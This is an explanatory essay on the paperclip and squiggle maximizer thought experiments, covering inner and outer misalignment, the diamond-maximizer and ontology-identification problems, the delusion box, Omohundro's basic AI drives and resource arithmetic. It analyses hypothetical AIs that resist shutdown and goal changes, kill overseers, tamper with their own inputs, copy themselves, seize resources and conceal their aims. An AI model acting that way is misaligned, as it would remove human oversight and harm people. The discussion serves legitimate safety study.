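# Whether a very capable AI would pursue a trivial goal, such as making copies of one molecule, without limit

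## The paperclip and molecular-shape examples

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It "wants" paperclips in the sense that it chooses its actions by how many paperclips it expects them to produce, whether or not it has feelings. Since 2003, writers on the risks of AI have used this thought experiment to ask what a machine far more capable than any human would do with a goal that humans find trivial. A later version replaces the paperclip with a molecular squiggle, a tiny arrangement of atoms that has no value to humans.

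The paperclip story usually starts with an AI of modest abilities, such as the roughly human-level one in an early version of *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place. That AI collects paperclips, earns money to buy them, or begins to manufacture them. Because greater intelligence would get it more paperclips, it improves its own intelligence, then uses the gain to improve itself further, until it far surpasses humans. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then expands into space. Humans die because the factories use up the matter and energy they need to live, not because the AI hates them. The story usually includes runaway self-improvement but doesn't require it. A later version of the same entry, the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, allows for a society so automated that a much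 less impressive AI could take it over with some fairly narrow trick.

### Where the example comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, mentioned paperclips in passing on 11 March 2003 in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He described hostile AIs whose only admirable quality was raw intelligence, which they would use to make paperclips without end. He added that this looks stupid to humans only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. In this remark, he did not explain how the AIs came to have the goal.

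The first well-known printed version of the paperclip example is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It could have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no urge to rebel, or it could have a sole goal that is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to alter that goal. He later describes how a project might fail. A well-meaning team of programmers could "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting machine would set about "transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, though nobody had asked for paperclips. Bostrom has since said that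 he does not expect the scenario to happen as told, and that he chose it to show the danger of building a superintelligence without knowing how to give it safe goals.

It is unclear who thought of it first. Yudkowsky's post came about five months before Bostrom's paper appeared, but authors write conference papers well before the conference, so the dates are weak evidence. The editors of the LessWrong entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

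### Two readings

In most retellings, somebody carelessly tells the AI to make paperclips, and the AI takes the instruction literally. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) comes close to this, with an AI that runs a factory and whose final goal is to maximize paperclip production. This is called outer misalignment, which means that the objective people gave the system was not what they wanted. Bostrom's 2003 example seems to fit too, since the programmers' mistake is in designing the goal, although he did not say what they wrote down or how paperclips got into it.

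On the other reading, the developers never had paperclips in mind. They aim at something sensible and train the system towards it by repeatedly adjusting the system so that its behaviour scores better against an objective. The system may end up with a different goal that happened to go along with high scores, and that goal could look arbitrary to humans. This mismatch between the system's goal and the training objective is called inner misalignment.

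Suppose the stray goal is "as many instances as possible of a certain pattern", with each instance counting the same. The smallest object that fits the pattern then gives the most value per gram. A one-gram steel paperclip contains roughly 10^22 atoms. If a molecular shape of 1,000 atoms satisfies the goal just as well, the same number of atoms would make about 10^19 of them, so an AI with this goal has no reason to make ordinary paperclips. In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky said roughly that in his original idea, people lose control of a superintelligence's goals, the resulting goals seem random to humans, and the thing that satisfies them best per gram happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip.

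The Alignment Forum entry also reports that Yudkowsky later said he had intended the lesson to be about inner misalignment. His statement is good evidence of what he meant, although it came about fifteen years later and the 2003 remark fits either reading. An earlier draft of the entry stated as fact that inner misalignment was the original meaning, and a later edit attributed the claim to Yudkowsky.

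By April 2023 at the latest, the editors had renamed the example "squiggle maximizer" so that people would not take it as a story about a badly worded order. They did not update the whole entry, which defines the squiggle maximizer by its molecular squiggles but a few lines later describes it as accumulating paperclips.

Some forum readers objected to the new name. They argued that the squiggle maximizer and the paperclip maximizer are different ideas despite their shared origin, and that a literal maker of paperclips is not an example of a squiggle maximizer. One reader also asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. The question is fair, because the point about value per gram explains why the objects would be tiny if the goal were to make as many instances of a pattern as possible, but it gives no reason to think that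 training produces goals of that kind.

The objectors seem right to distinguish the causes, because the remedies differ. Better wording would have saved the factory owner, but it wouldn't help developers whose objective was fine and whose system learned something else. Once the goal is in place, though, an AI whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is squiggles face the same decisions about matter, energy and the people who might switch them off.

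### Goals, utility and the two theses

An old objection to the story is that such a clever machine would notice that paperclips are pointless. Keith Henson raised a version of it with Yudkowsky on SL4, another mailing list. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, had argued that an AI could learn everything it needs to turn its surroundings into paperclips without changing its purpose: "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Henson replied that if the AI began to think about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which do the job better, and then reconsider whether to stick papers together at all and make magnetic media instead.

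For Henson's AI, as for an office worker, paperclips are an instrumental goal, something an agent wants only because it helps with a final goal. The worker's final goal is to keep pages in order, so a worker who is shown a better fastener loses interest in paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has paperclips as its final goal, so learning that report covers hold paper better gives it no reason to switch to them, even if it knows what people use paperclips for.

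Bostrom argued that such an AI would not decide to want something better. An agent judges its options, including changing its own goals, by the goals it has at the time. If it now wants X, and becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, it will judge the change to be a mistake. Bostrom used this argument mainly to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately remove its own friendliness, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to make paperclips. He limited the argument to machines with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal. It need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. Whether training would produce such a machine is a separate and important question.

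A utility function is the usual way to make "a definite goal" exact. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky made the number proportional to how many paperclips there are times how many seconds each lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts an hour is worth 3,600, the same as two clips that last half an hour each. This rule rewards protecting existing paperclips as well as making new ones, whereas a count of clips manufactured would reward only making them.

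Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to, so they need a way to compare gambles. Expected utility is the average of an action's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose utility is simply the number of paperclips. A plan that is certain to yield 1,000 clips has an expected utility of 1,000. A risky plan with a 1 percent chance of a million clips and a 99 percent chance of none has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. A maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, takes the risky plan, even though it will almost certainly end up with no clips.

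Yudkowsky's maximizer does not have to be all-knowing. It only has to prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. He calls an agent with these limits a "bounded maximizer". The term can be confusing, because the bound is on how much the agent can calculate, not on how many paperclips it wants.

Whether an AI's goal is open-ended or bounded depends on the shape of its utility function. If n is the number of paperclips, U(n) = n describes an open-ended goal, because every additional paperclip adds utility. U(n) = min(n, 1,000,000) describes a bounded goal, because utility stops increasing after the millionth paperclip. An agent with the bounded goal can still be a maximizer, since it can still choose whatever action has the highest expected utility.

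Two general claims connect these definitions to the story. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted Yudkowsky's brief statements of both on Econlib (2016) and replied to them. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system that could out-think every living engineer might care only about paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. His complaint is partly fair, because the statement combined several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. One was the rejection of moral internalism, which is roughly the view that whoever sees that something is right must be moved to do it. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to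 build. The main objections to it concern moral reasoning and what training favours. The LessWrong editors have slightly softened a related claim about where human values come from. They once wrote in their entry that human values "don't" spontaneously emerge from a generic optimization process, and they now write that human values "seem unlikely to".

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An AI devoted to paperclips and an AI devoted to curing cancer would both get less done if somebody switched them off. Yudkowsky, as quoted on Econlib, argued that a paperclip-making AI would endanger humans because their atoms could be made into paperclips, so leaving a person alive would mean fewer paperclips. He expected the same AI to improve itself, perfect its technology and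 gain control of resources in order to make more paperclips.

If instrumental convergence holds, the triviality of paperclips does not matter, so the Alignment Forum entry also lists other goals. An AI whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might convert all the matter it could reach into computing hardware. An AI with the goal of maximizing smiles, which its makers had taken for a sign of happiness, might rearrange human faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. An AI with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by killing everybody who might develop the disease. Researchers use a similar example, the diamond maximizer, to study how one could define a physical goal at all. It is an imagined AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond.

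### What would have to be true

The orthogonality thesis, if correct, shows only that an AI could have a trivial goal. Whether real systems would have one depends on what people ask of them and what goals they have after training. An AI maximizing such a goal would take over a planet only if that had a higher expected utility than running one good factory, which depends on what the AI can do, what the attempt would require and how likely people are to stop it. An open-ended goal, by definition, has no point at which it is satisfied and the AI stops of its own accord. An AI with a bounded goal might not stop either, though such a goal looks much safer. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, an agent that wants only ten paperclips might go on taking resources after it has apparently made all ten.

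## Stating a molecular structure as a goal

The paperclip and squiggle stories assume that an AI can have the goal of making a particular kind of object. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, posed the diamond maximizer problem to find out what it would take to give an AI such a goal on purpose. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Computing power is unlimited so that slow hardware can't explain a failure.

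They picked diamond because it looks like an easy case. People can define diamond without settling what happiness or fairness is. If they cannot get an AI to pursue even the goal of making diamond, then the complexity of human welfare is not the only reason it is hard to get an AI to pursue welfare.

### The proposed definition

The usual proposal counts the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the time that carbon atoms spend in this state, added up over all of them:

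U = Σ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the time that carbon atom i spends bonded to exactly four others, measured by a clock travelling with the atom. An atom deep inside a diamond that lasts a million years adds a million years to the score.

The definition fits diamond closely but not exactly. Atoms at the surface of a diamond lack a fourth carbon neighbour and do not count, so one large lump scores slightly better than the same carbon as dust. Some things that nobody would call diamond do count. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature, but a fifth of its carbon scores because each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others. This is harmless, since a maximizer would get a far higher score from solid diamond. However, the definition gives an AI no reason to prefer a jeweller's diamond to lonsdaleite, a rare mineral whose carbon atoms have the same four bonds but stack in a different pattern.

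These misfits are mild, and somebody who only wanted to learn how to direct an AI toward a chosen goal might accept them. Misfits nobody has thought of are more worrying, because a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest, including arrangements of matter that the definition's author never imagined. The proposal leaves the exact meaning of "bonded" open, provided that people would still recognise the highest-scoring arrangement as diamond. But checking that condition requires knowing which arrangement scores highest, which is what the AI would be searching for.

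### Four ways to count

The definition bases the score on how long the molecules exist, much as Yudkowsky's utility function does for paperclips. A programmer could just as easily have chosen another way of counting, and the choice greatly affects what the AI would do.

Suppose an AI has 100 days and enough matter for 1,000 copies of some molecular shape. Building all 1,000 copies takes a day, and so does breaking them up. The AI could build the copies on the first day and keep them, or it could build them on odd days and break them up on even days.

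| What counts | Build once and keep | Build and break up | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies ever made | 1,000 | 50,000 | Rapid turnover |
| Copies existing at the end of day 100 | 1,000 | 0 | A rush to the date |
| Total time in existence | 99,000 copy-days | Almost none | Preservation |
| Copies in the AI's own collection at the end of day 100 | 1,000 | 0 | Guarding and acquiring |

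An AI whose goal counts every copy ever made would destroy finished copies to reuse their atoms. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a simpler example of this problem: if designers reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, it soon learns that turning in circles works best. The programmer could try to count each copy only once, but would then need a rule for whether a rebuilt copy is a new one, and atoms have no marks that identify them individually.

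If the goal is to have as many copies as possible on a set date, only the count on that date matters. The AI could keep all its matter as machinery until shortly before the deadline, then convert as much as possible into copies, including the machinery. The copies would count even if they fell apart a second later.

Scoring the AI by total time rewards an early start and safe storage, although the AI might still delay making copies if building more factories first would give it a much larger stock later. However, if the universe lasts forever, a single copy that never decays earns an infinite score, and the sum can no longer rank one plan above another.

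Under the collection rule, taking a copy from somebody else adds as much as building one, so the AI need not make anything. Under the other three rules, a change of owner adds nothing. The AI's behavior also depends on how "own" is defined. If it means everything inside a certain fence, the easiest way to enlarge the collection may be to move the fence so that it encloses more copies.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

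Suppose the programmers have settled on a definition of diamond and a way of counting it. The AI chooses its actions by predicting their results, so the program has to identify the diamond in those predictions, which is difficult even for a goal that seemed easy to specify.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, shows why. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into the observations and rewards it receives, gives simpler programs more weight, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power, which the diamond problem allows. A program that predicts a camera's images perfectly may well contain a detailed model of a diamond mine, but there is no general rule for working out from an arbitrary program how much diamond it represents.

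The programmers might therefore allow only models in a format they understand. If, like nineteenth-century chemists, they knew about atoms but not what atoms consist of, they might restrict the AI to simulated universes of indivisible atoms, where each carbon atom is labelled 6 and has a list of its neighbours. The utility function would count the 6s with exactly four 6s on their lists, and it would work perfectly for any universe in that format.

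Then the AI observes nuclear and quantum effects. None of its permitted models describes the real universe directly, so it uses the simplest one that still fits the data. That is probably a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI then chooses its actions to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It is hard to say what it would do, but it would not obviously turn real carbon into real diamond.

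Letting the AI believe in quantum physics does not help if the old utility function assigns zero value to any universe without indivisible carbon atoms. The AI would then understand the world correctly but be indifferent to nearly all of it, and it would act on the tiny chance that the old physics is true.

Researchers call this the problem of ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world includes, and the problem is to keep a goal referring to the intended things when the AI's ontology changes in ways its makers could not foresee. A discovery in physics is the clearest example of such a change, but probably not the first that would occur. A learning system may reorganise how it stores its knowledge to compute faster, and the part of the model that stood for carbon may then stand for something else.

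De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, offered a method for adapting a goal to such a change. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five squares. The method searches for a translation φ from states of the new model to states of the old one that makes each model reproduce the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. Each new state then gets the utility of the old states it translates to, written U(φ(s)) in the simplest case.

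In the best of ten runs, the translation matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent therefore still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but no person chose it and the original goal does not imply it.

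De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, it becomes too slow for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The corridor is also an unusually easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the end, while carbon atoms carry no such signal.

A person would say that carbon turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, but nobody has a general formula for making that step, and parts of it depend on what one cares about. For example, an AI that knew only about atoms would recognize only one kind of carbon. Once it learned about neutrons, it would recognize several, including carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is radioactive. Its old goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), connects the problem to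 an older debate about how the concepts of one theory reduce to those of another. That debate is complicated partly because different underlying arrangements can make up the same higher-level thing.

The AI could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, which seems a good idea as long as it can still identify them. If it also defined "programmer" in terms of atoms, the same change in its theory of physics could make this safeguard fail.

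Later work has addressed parts of the problem. One idea is to restrict the AI to causal models, so that a goal could refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond. This doesn't settle whether the relevant cause is the stone, the light bouncing off it or the geology that produced it. Another idea is to train a second program to translate the AI's model into answers that people understand. The forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* discusses whether such a translator could learn from a limited set of human answers. One reader objected in the comments that a preference for simple translators might rule out the honest one, since translating a very large and sophisticated model may take a complicated program.

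Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel worked on naturalized induction, the related problem of how an agent that is part of the physical world should learn about that world. Kosoy explains their theory in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). None of these efforts has produced a program that would maximize diamond.

### Goals about sensor readings

The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings, because camera images keep the same format whatever the correct physics turns out to be. They could connect a diamond detector to a reward signal and build an agent that maximizes the signal.

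Ring and Orseau analysed what happens when such an agent can control its own inputs. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it, such as a picture of diamonds taped over the camera. Let p be the probability the agent gives to having a working box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even on the generous assumption that honest work earns full reward whenever there is no box. The box wins once

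p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work would earn 0.5 on average, the agent switches when it is about 67 percent sure of the box, or sooner. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent. Three of them use the box: one that maximizes reward, one that pursues a goal stated in terms of observations, and one that tries to predict its own inputs. The fourth seeks knowledge. An ideal version of it would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from a picture it put there itself, but it does not value diamond either. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments and give proofs only where they could.

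An AI that sees a false picture of diamonds may still be dangerous. In a further, simplified case, where the environment can also alter the agent's code, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. It already has the highest possible reward, so it only needs to prevent anyone from taking that reward away.

These problems arise even though programmers who ask for diamond know what they want about as exactly as anyone is likely to. Michael Cohen, who studies how advanced reward-trained agents would behave, discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* why it is hard to convey a goal to such agents even when people know exactly what they want.

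Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. An agent that understood what the taped picture was would predict no extra diamond from it and so would have no reason to use it. Hibbard grants that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. A person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may die trying to dry their hair. This seems right, and it is probably the best answer to the delusion box. But a model can be accurate about every particle and still have no part that the programmers can identify as diamond, so this fix for tampering still requires solving ontology identification.

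### Turner's training proposal

Modern developers usually train a large network rather than write down a utility function. A network that has learned from enough pictures and text has a usable concept of diamond without anybody defining one. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might connect that concept to an AI's motives. His account is a detailed but untested story about a possible future system.

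In the story, developers train a network to predict large amounts of data and to imitate humans in simulations, including humans walking towards diamonds. They then put it in control of a robot, reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire or a shiny white object. They do this early, before the AI knows enough about its training to behave well just to get the reward. Turner expects this training to produce a "shard", his term for a learned influence that affects decisions when certain situations activate it. Here it would be something like "if a diamond is near, approach it".

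The AI then trains on harder tasks, including chess games and mazes, that each end at a diamond. To teach it to go for more diamonds, the developers also reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five, an average of 2.5, and penalise it for choosing a guaranteed two. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to think about its own motives. If diamond is still the main one, the AI will protect its motives from further change, as Bostrom argued an agent with a clear top goal would. In the story it then kills everyone and makes a great deal of diamond. Turner counts this as success because the exercise tests only whether people could choose the goal.

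The plan needs no exact definition, because the AI steers towards typical diamonds as it already understands them. Turner's answer to the delusion box resembles Hibbard's. Somebody who values time with friends does not try to trick themselves into believing they are with friends, because the trick is worthless by their present values.

Critics disputed nearly every step. One argued that tasks requiring real thinking would reward many motives unrelated to diamond, and that the diamond-related ones might concern glittering things or gems cut in a certain style. The critic added that small differences in how the AI later resolved conflicts among its motives could decide which survived. Turner replied that such motives could exist alongside a strong one for diamond, which would lead the AI to reject any plan that produced no diamond. He agreed that the right motive might fail to form and called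 this a main way the proposal could fail.

Another criticism is that the plan never rewards the AI for causing more diamond to exist. It rewards being near diamond, which is closest to the collection rule, and an AI trained this way might never think of manufacturing any. It might even dislike diamonds that are far away. This objection looks correct, though better rewards might fix the plan. It also shows how easily someone trying to specify one simple thing can reward something similar instead.

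Critics also pointed out that the original task was to build an AI that definitely maximizes diamond, not one that just makes a lot of it. Turner agrees that these are different. In a December 2022 note, he wrote that his story does not aim at a diamond maximizer, and that getting an agent to settle on optimizing a single quantity like diamond seems "extremely hard and anti-natural". His side thinks the original problem was badly chosen, while the other side thinks a recipe that happened to work would teach little about how to aim a powerful mind in general.

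On either view, nobody currently knows how to make an AI maximize a molecular structure of their choosing. That counts against the version of the paperclip story in which a careless owner types in an order and the AI pursues it literally and without limit. It is much weaker evidence against trivial goals that arise by accident. The atomic-physics AI and the reward-seeking AI both have goals that nobody chose and that are as pointless as making paperclips. The first maximizes diamond in a universe that does not exist, and the second maximizes a number in its own circuits.

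## Why making as many as possible calls for ever more resources

Suppose an AI has, for whatever reason, the open-ended paperclip goal U(n) = n. More steel, electricity or time would always be useful to it.

The same reasoning applies to things that are not raw materials. A better wire-bending machine makes more clips per hour, and freedom from interference keeps the machine running. If the AI expects to make 10^20 more clips if nobody shuts it down, and none if somebody does, then a precaution that lowers the chance of a shutdown by one in a million adds 10^14 clips to the expected total. At a gram each, that is nearly three weeks of the world's present steel output. The AI would therefore go to great trouble to reduce a risk that most humans would ignore.

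### Omohundro's "basic AI drives"

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro stated this argument in a general form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. The word does not imply an urge or a feeling.

His usual example is a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. He works through the case in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a particular roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently. More computing power would improve its play, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would store copies of itself in distant places so that one accident could not end its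 play. It would improve its algorithms early, because each improvement takes effort only once and helps in every later game.

The robot would also resist any attempt to add checkers to its goals, for the reason Bostrom gave about changes of goal. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An AI that had become very poor might agree to promote a marketer's products for payment, and one facing destruction might accept a new goal that kept part of the old one.

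These drives compete for the same resources. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, a paperclip maximizer would use steel to guard its factories until another tonne used that way was expected to save only as many clips as it would make if turned into wire. It would even let itself be destroyed if a successor would make more clips.

Critics have found the chess example absurd. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that, by this argument, people should fear even simple chess algorithms. An ordinary chess program does have something like a goal, but it can only choose moves on a board, and nothing in its calculations represents a power cable or a bank. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro restricted the argument to sufficiently powerful systems that can model the future effects of their actions. This answers the objection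 about simple programs but leaves open how much modelling is enough. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes another condition explicit by stating each drive with an "if". The system should try to get more resources if they would help it play better chess, so the drive disappears when they would not help. Theorems about randomly chosen goals address how many possible goals meet such conditions.

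An AI might also seek ever more resources for a goal with no physical product, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits this example to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that a machine with that goal might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof. The proof itself could fit in a notebook, so nearly all of that matter would be used for the search.

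Minsky's machine needs a planet only if it lacks computing power. If it expected to find the proof within a week on its existing hardware, demolishing a planet would just delay it. A paperclip maximizer, however, needs more matter for every additional paperclip. Work on the Riemann hypothesis could also be finished, although finishing might not make the machine stop, for reasons that also apply to goals with a fixed quantity.

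### How much there is to use

Steelmakers produced 1,848.9 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to *World Steel in Figures 2026*, a yearly summary from the industry association worldsteel. At one gram per clip, that would make about 1.8 × 10^15 paperclips a year, or 59 million a second.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and roughly a third of it is iron, enough for about 2 × 10^27 paperclips. Steelmakers would need about a trillion years to use up that iron at the 2025 rate, but only 40 years if they could double their output every year. Most of the iron lies in the Earth's core, under 2,900 kilometres of rock, and nobody knows whether any technology could reach it. For a long time, a shortage of mines, furnaces and power would limit the AI's production more than a shortage of iron.

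A diamond maximizer would look for carbon instead. The average person, counting children, weighs about 50 kilograms, of which about 9 are carbon. The world's 8.2 billion people therefore contain around 75 million tonnes of carbon, enough for a diamond cube about 280 metres on each side. Other stores of carbon are far larger. The figures below are rounded, and the one for the crust is particularly uncertain.

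| Where the carbon is | Tonnes of carbon | Human bodies as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 75 million | All of it |
| All living things | 550 billion | About 1 part in 7,000 |
| Rocks of the Earth's crust | 70 million billion | About 1 part in a billion |

### Whether the AI would want people's atoms

The Alignment Forum entry quotes the best-known version of the argument about people's atoms: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This argument is correct in the long run, but it doesn't explain well why people would be in danger early on.

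An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips. All living people together contain about 30,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in less than ten minutes. An AI that needed iron would do better to open another mine than to take it from people, and one that needed carbon to make diamond would do better to quarry limestone.

Land is a much more plausible reason for conflict than the material in people's bodies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter, so sunlight delivers that much energy in about ten days. Making a gram of steel takes about 21,000 joules, by worldsteel's industry average. The Earth has about 18,000 square metres of land for each living person. Solar panels that covered this area and captured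 a fifth of the light could power the production of well over a million clips a day, whereas the iron in the person's body would make only four clips in total. An AI that put panels and factories where people grow food would starve them even if it had no use for their bodies.

Waste heat could also kill people, since nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, while human industry uses about 20 trillion. If an AI's industry ran on nuclear power and doubled its energy use every year from today's level, its heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, the surface would warm by something like 50 degrees Celsius. Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming, because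 the ground would have absorbed most of that light anyway, and factories far out in space would cause none. The danger therefore depends on the AI growing quickly on Earth and using other sources of power.

People could also threaten the AI's plans by shutting it down or building a rival AI with a different goal. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of a shutdown reduced the expected number of clips by 10^14, thousands of times more than the AI could make from the iron in every human body. If the AI thought people posed even that small a risk, and that it could remove them safely using few resources, it would have a strong reason to do so. But an attack could itself provoke a shutdown, so this reason is strongest for an AI that is powerful enough to win easily but not so powerful that it can ignore people.

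People often reply that a powerful AI would leave the Earth because space contains far more matter and energy. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued along these lines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that better sources elsewhere are no reason to ignore the Earth. Anyone who expects the AI to leave people alone has to think that stripping the Earth would take more resources than it yielded.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support this with a simple mathematical model. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which stands for the place where humans live, but its actions there can use up or produce resources. They prove that every best plan includes taking resources from the human region if some set of actions there yields more resources than it uses, and the surplus would let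 the agent do better elsewhere than it could without resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region but would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

In their worked example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. In a region it doesn't care about, it destroys every digit, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to change. In a region it does care about, it makes as many 1s as its other aims allow and destroys nearly all the other digits. It leaves such a region mostly unchanged only if the region already had the contents it wanted.

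The proofs are easy, as the paper acknowledges, and most of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. In the model, the agent always finds the best plan and stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody in that universe can damage it. The model is still useful because it shows what someone would have to deny to expect the AI to leave humans alone.

The universe is so large, and the Earth intercepts so little of the Sun's light (less than one two-billionth), that an AI that cared even a little about people could leave them that light and give up very little. A pure paperclip maximizer, however, would count every clip it gave up. Before energy losses, that light could power the production of several trillion clips a second, and with U(n) = n each clip adds the same value however many already exist. A small amount of concern for people could therefore matter a great deal, provided it was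 enough to outweigh those clips.

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. The book argues that a superintelligence with goals foreign to humans would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and that people would die as a result. For the early stages, the figures above support the book's argument about land and energy much better than its argument about atoms.

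### When to stop building factories

A paperclip maximizer may make few paperclips at first. It can turn a tonne of steel into a million clips today, or into machinery that helps produce several tonnes of steel later. The better choice depends on how fast the AI can grow, how much less it values later clips, and how likely it is to lose everything while it waits.

Suppose the AI can turn its whole stock of machinery into clips at any time. Let g be the yearly growth of the stock, r the yearly rate at which the AI discounts the future, and h the yearly chance that it loses everything. Waiting another year is better when

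(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1 + r

Suppose the AI has enough machinery to make 1,000 clips, the stock of machinery doubles every year, the discount rate is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 5 percent. Then the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 1.1. Waiting ten years is worth about 236,000 clips in present terms, compared with 1,000 for converting everything now. If growth later falls to 12 percent, the left side drops to about 1.06, which is below 1.1, so the AI should start making clips.

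Under U(n) = n, later clips are worth as much as earlier ones, so r would be zero unless somebody built a discount into the AI's goal. Yudkowsky's rule, which counts how long each clip lasts, gives the AI only a weak reason to hurry. If clips can last for another billion years, delaying production by a year loses about a billionth of their total value. Growth of even a thousandth of a percent a year would easily make up for that.

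The AI could therefore spend a very long time building mines, power stations and spacecraft while making hardly any paperclips. Someone watching it during this period could not tell from its products whether its goal was to make paperclips, diamonds or something else.

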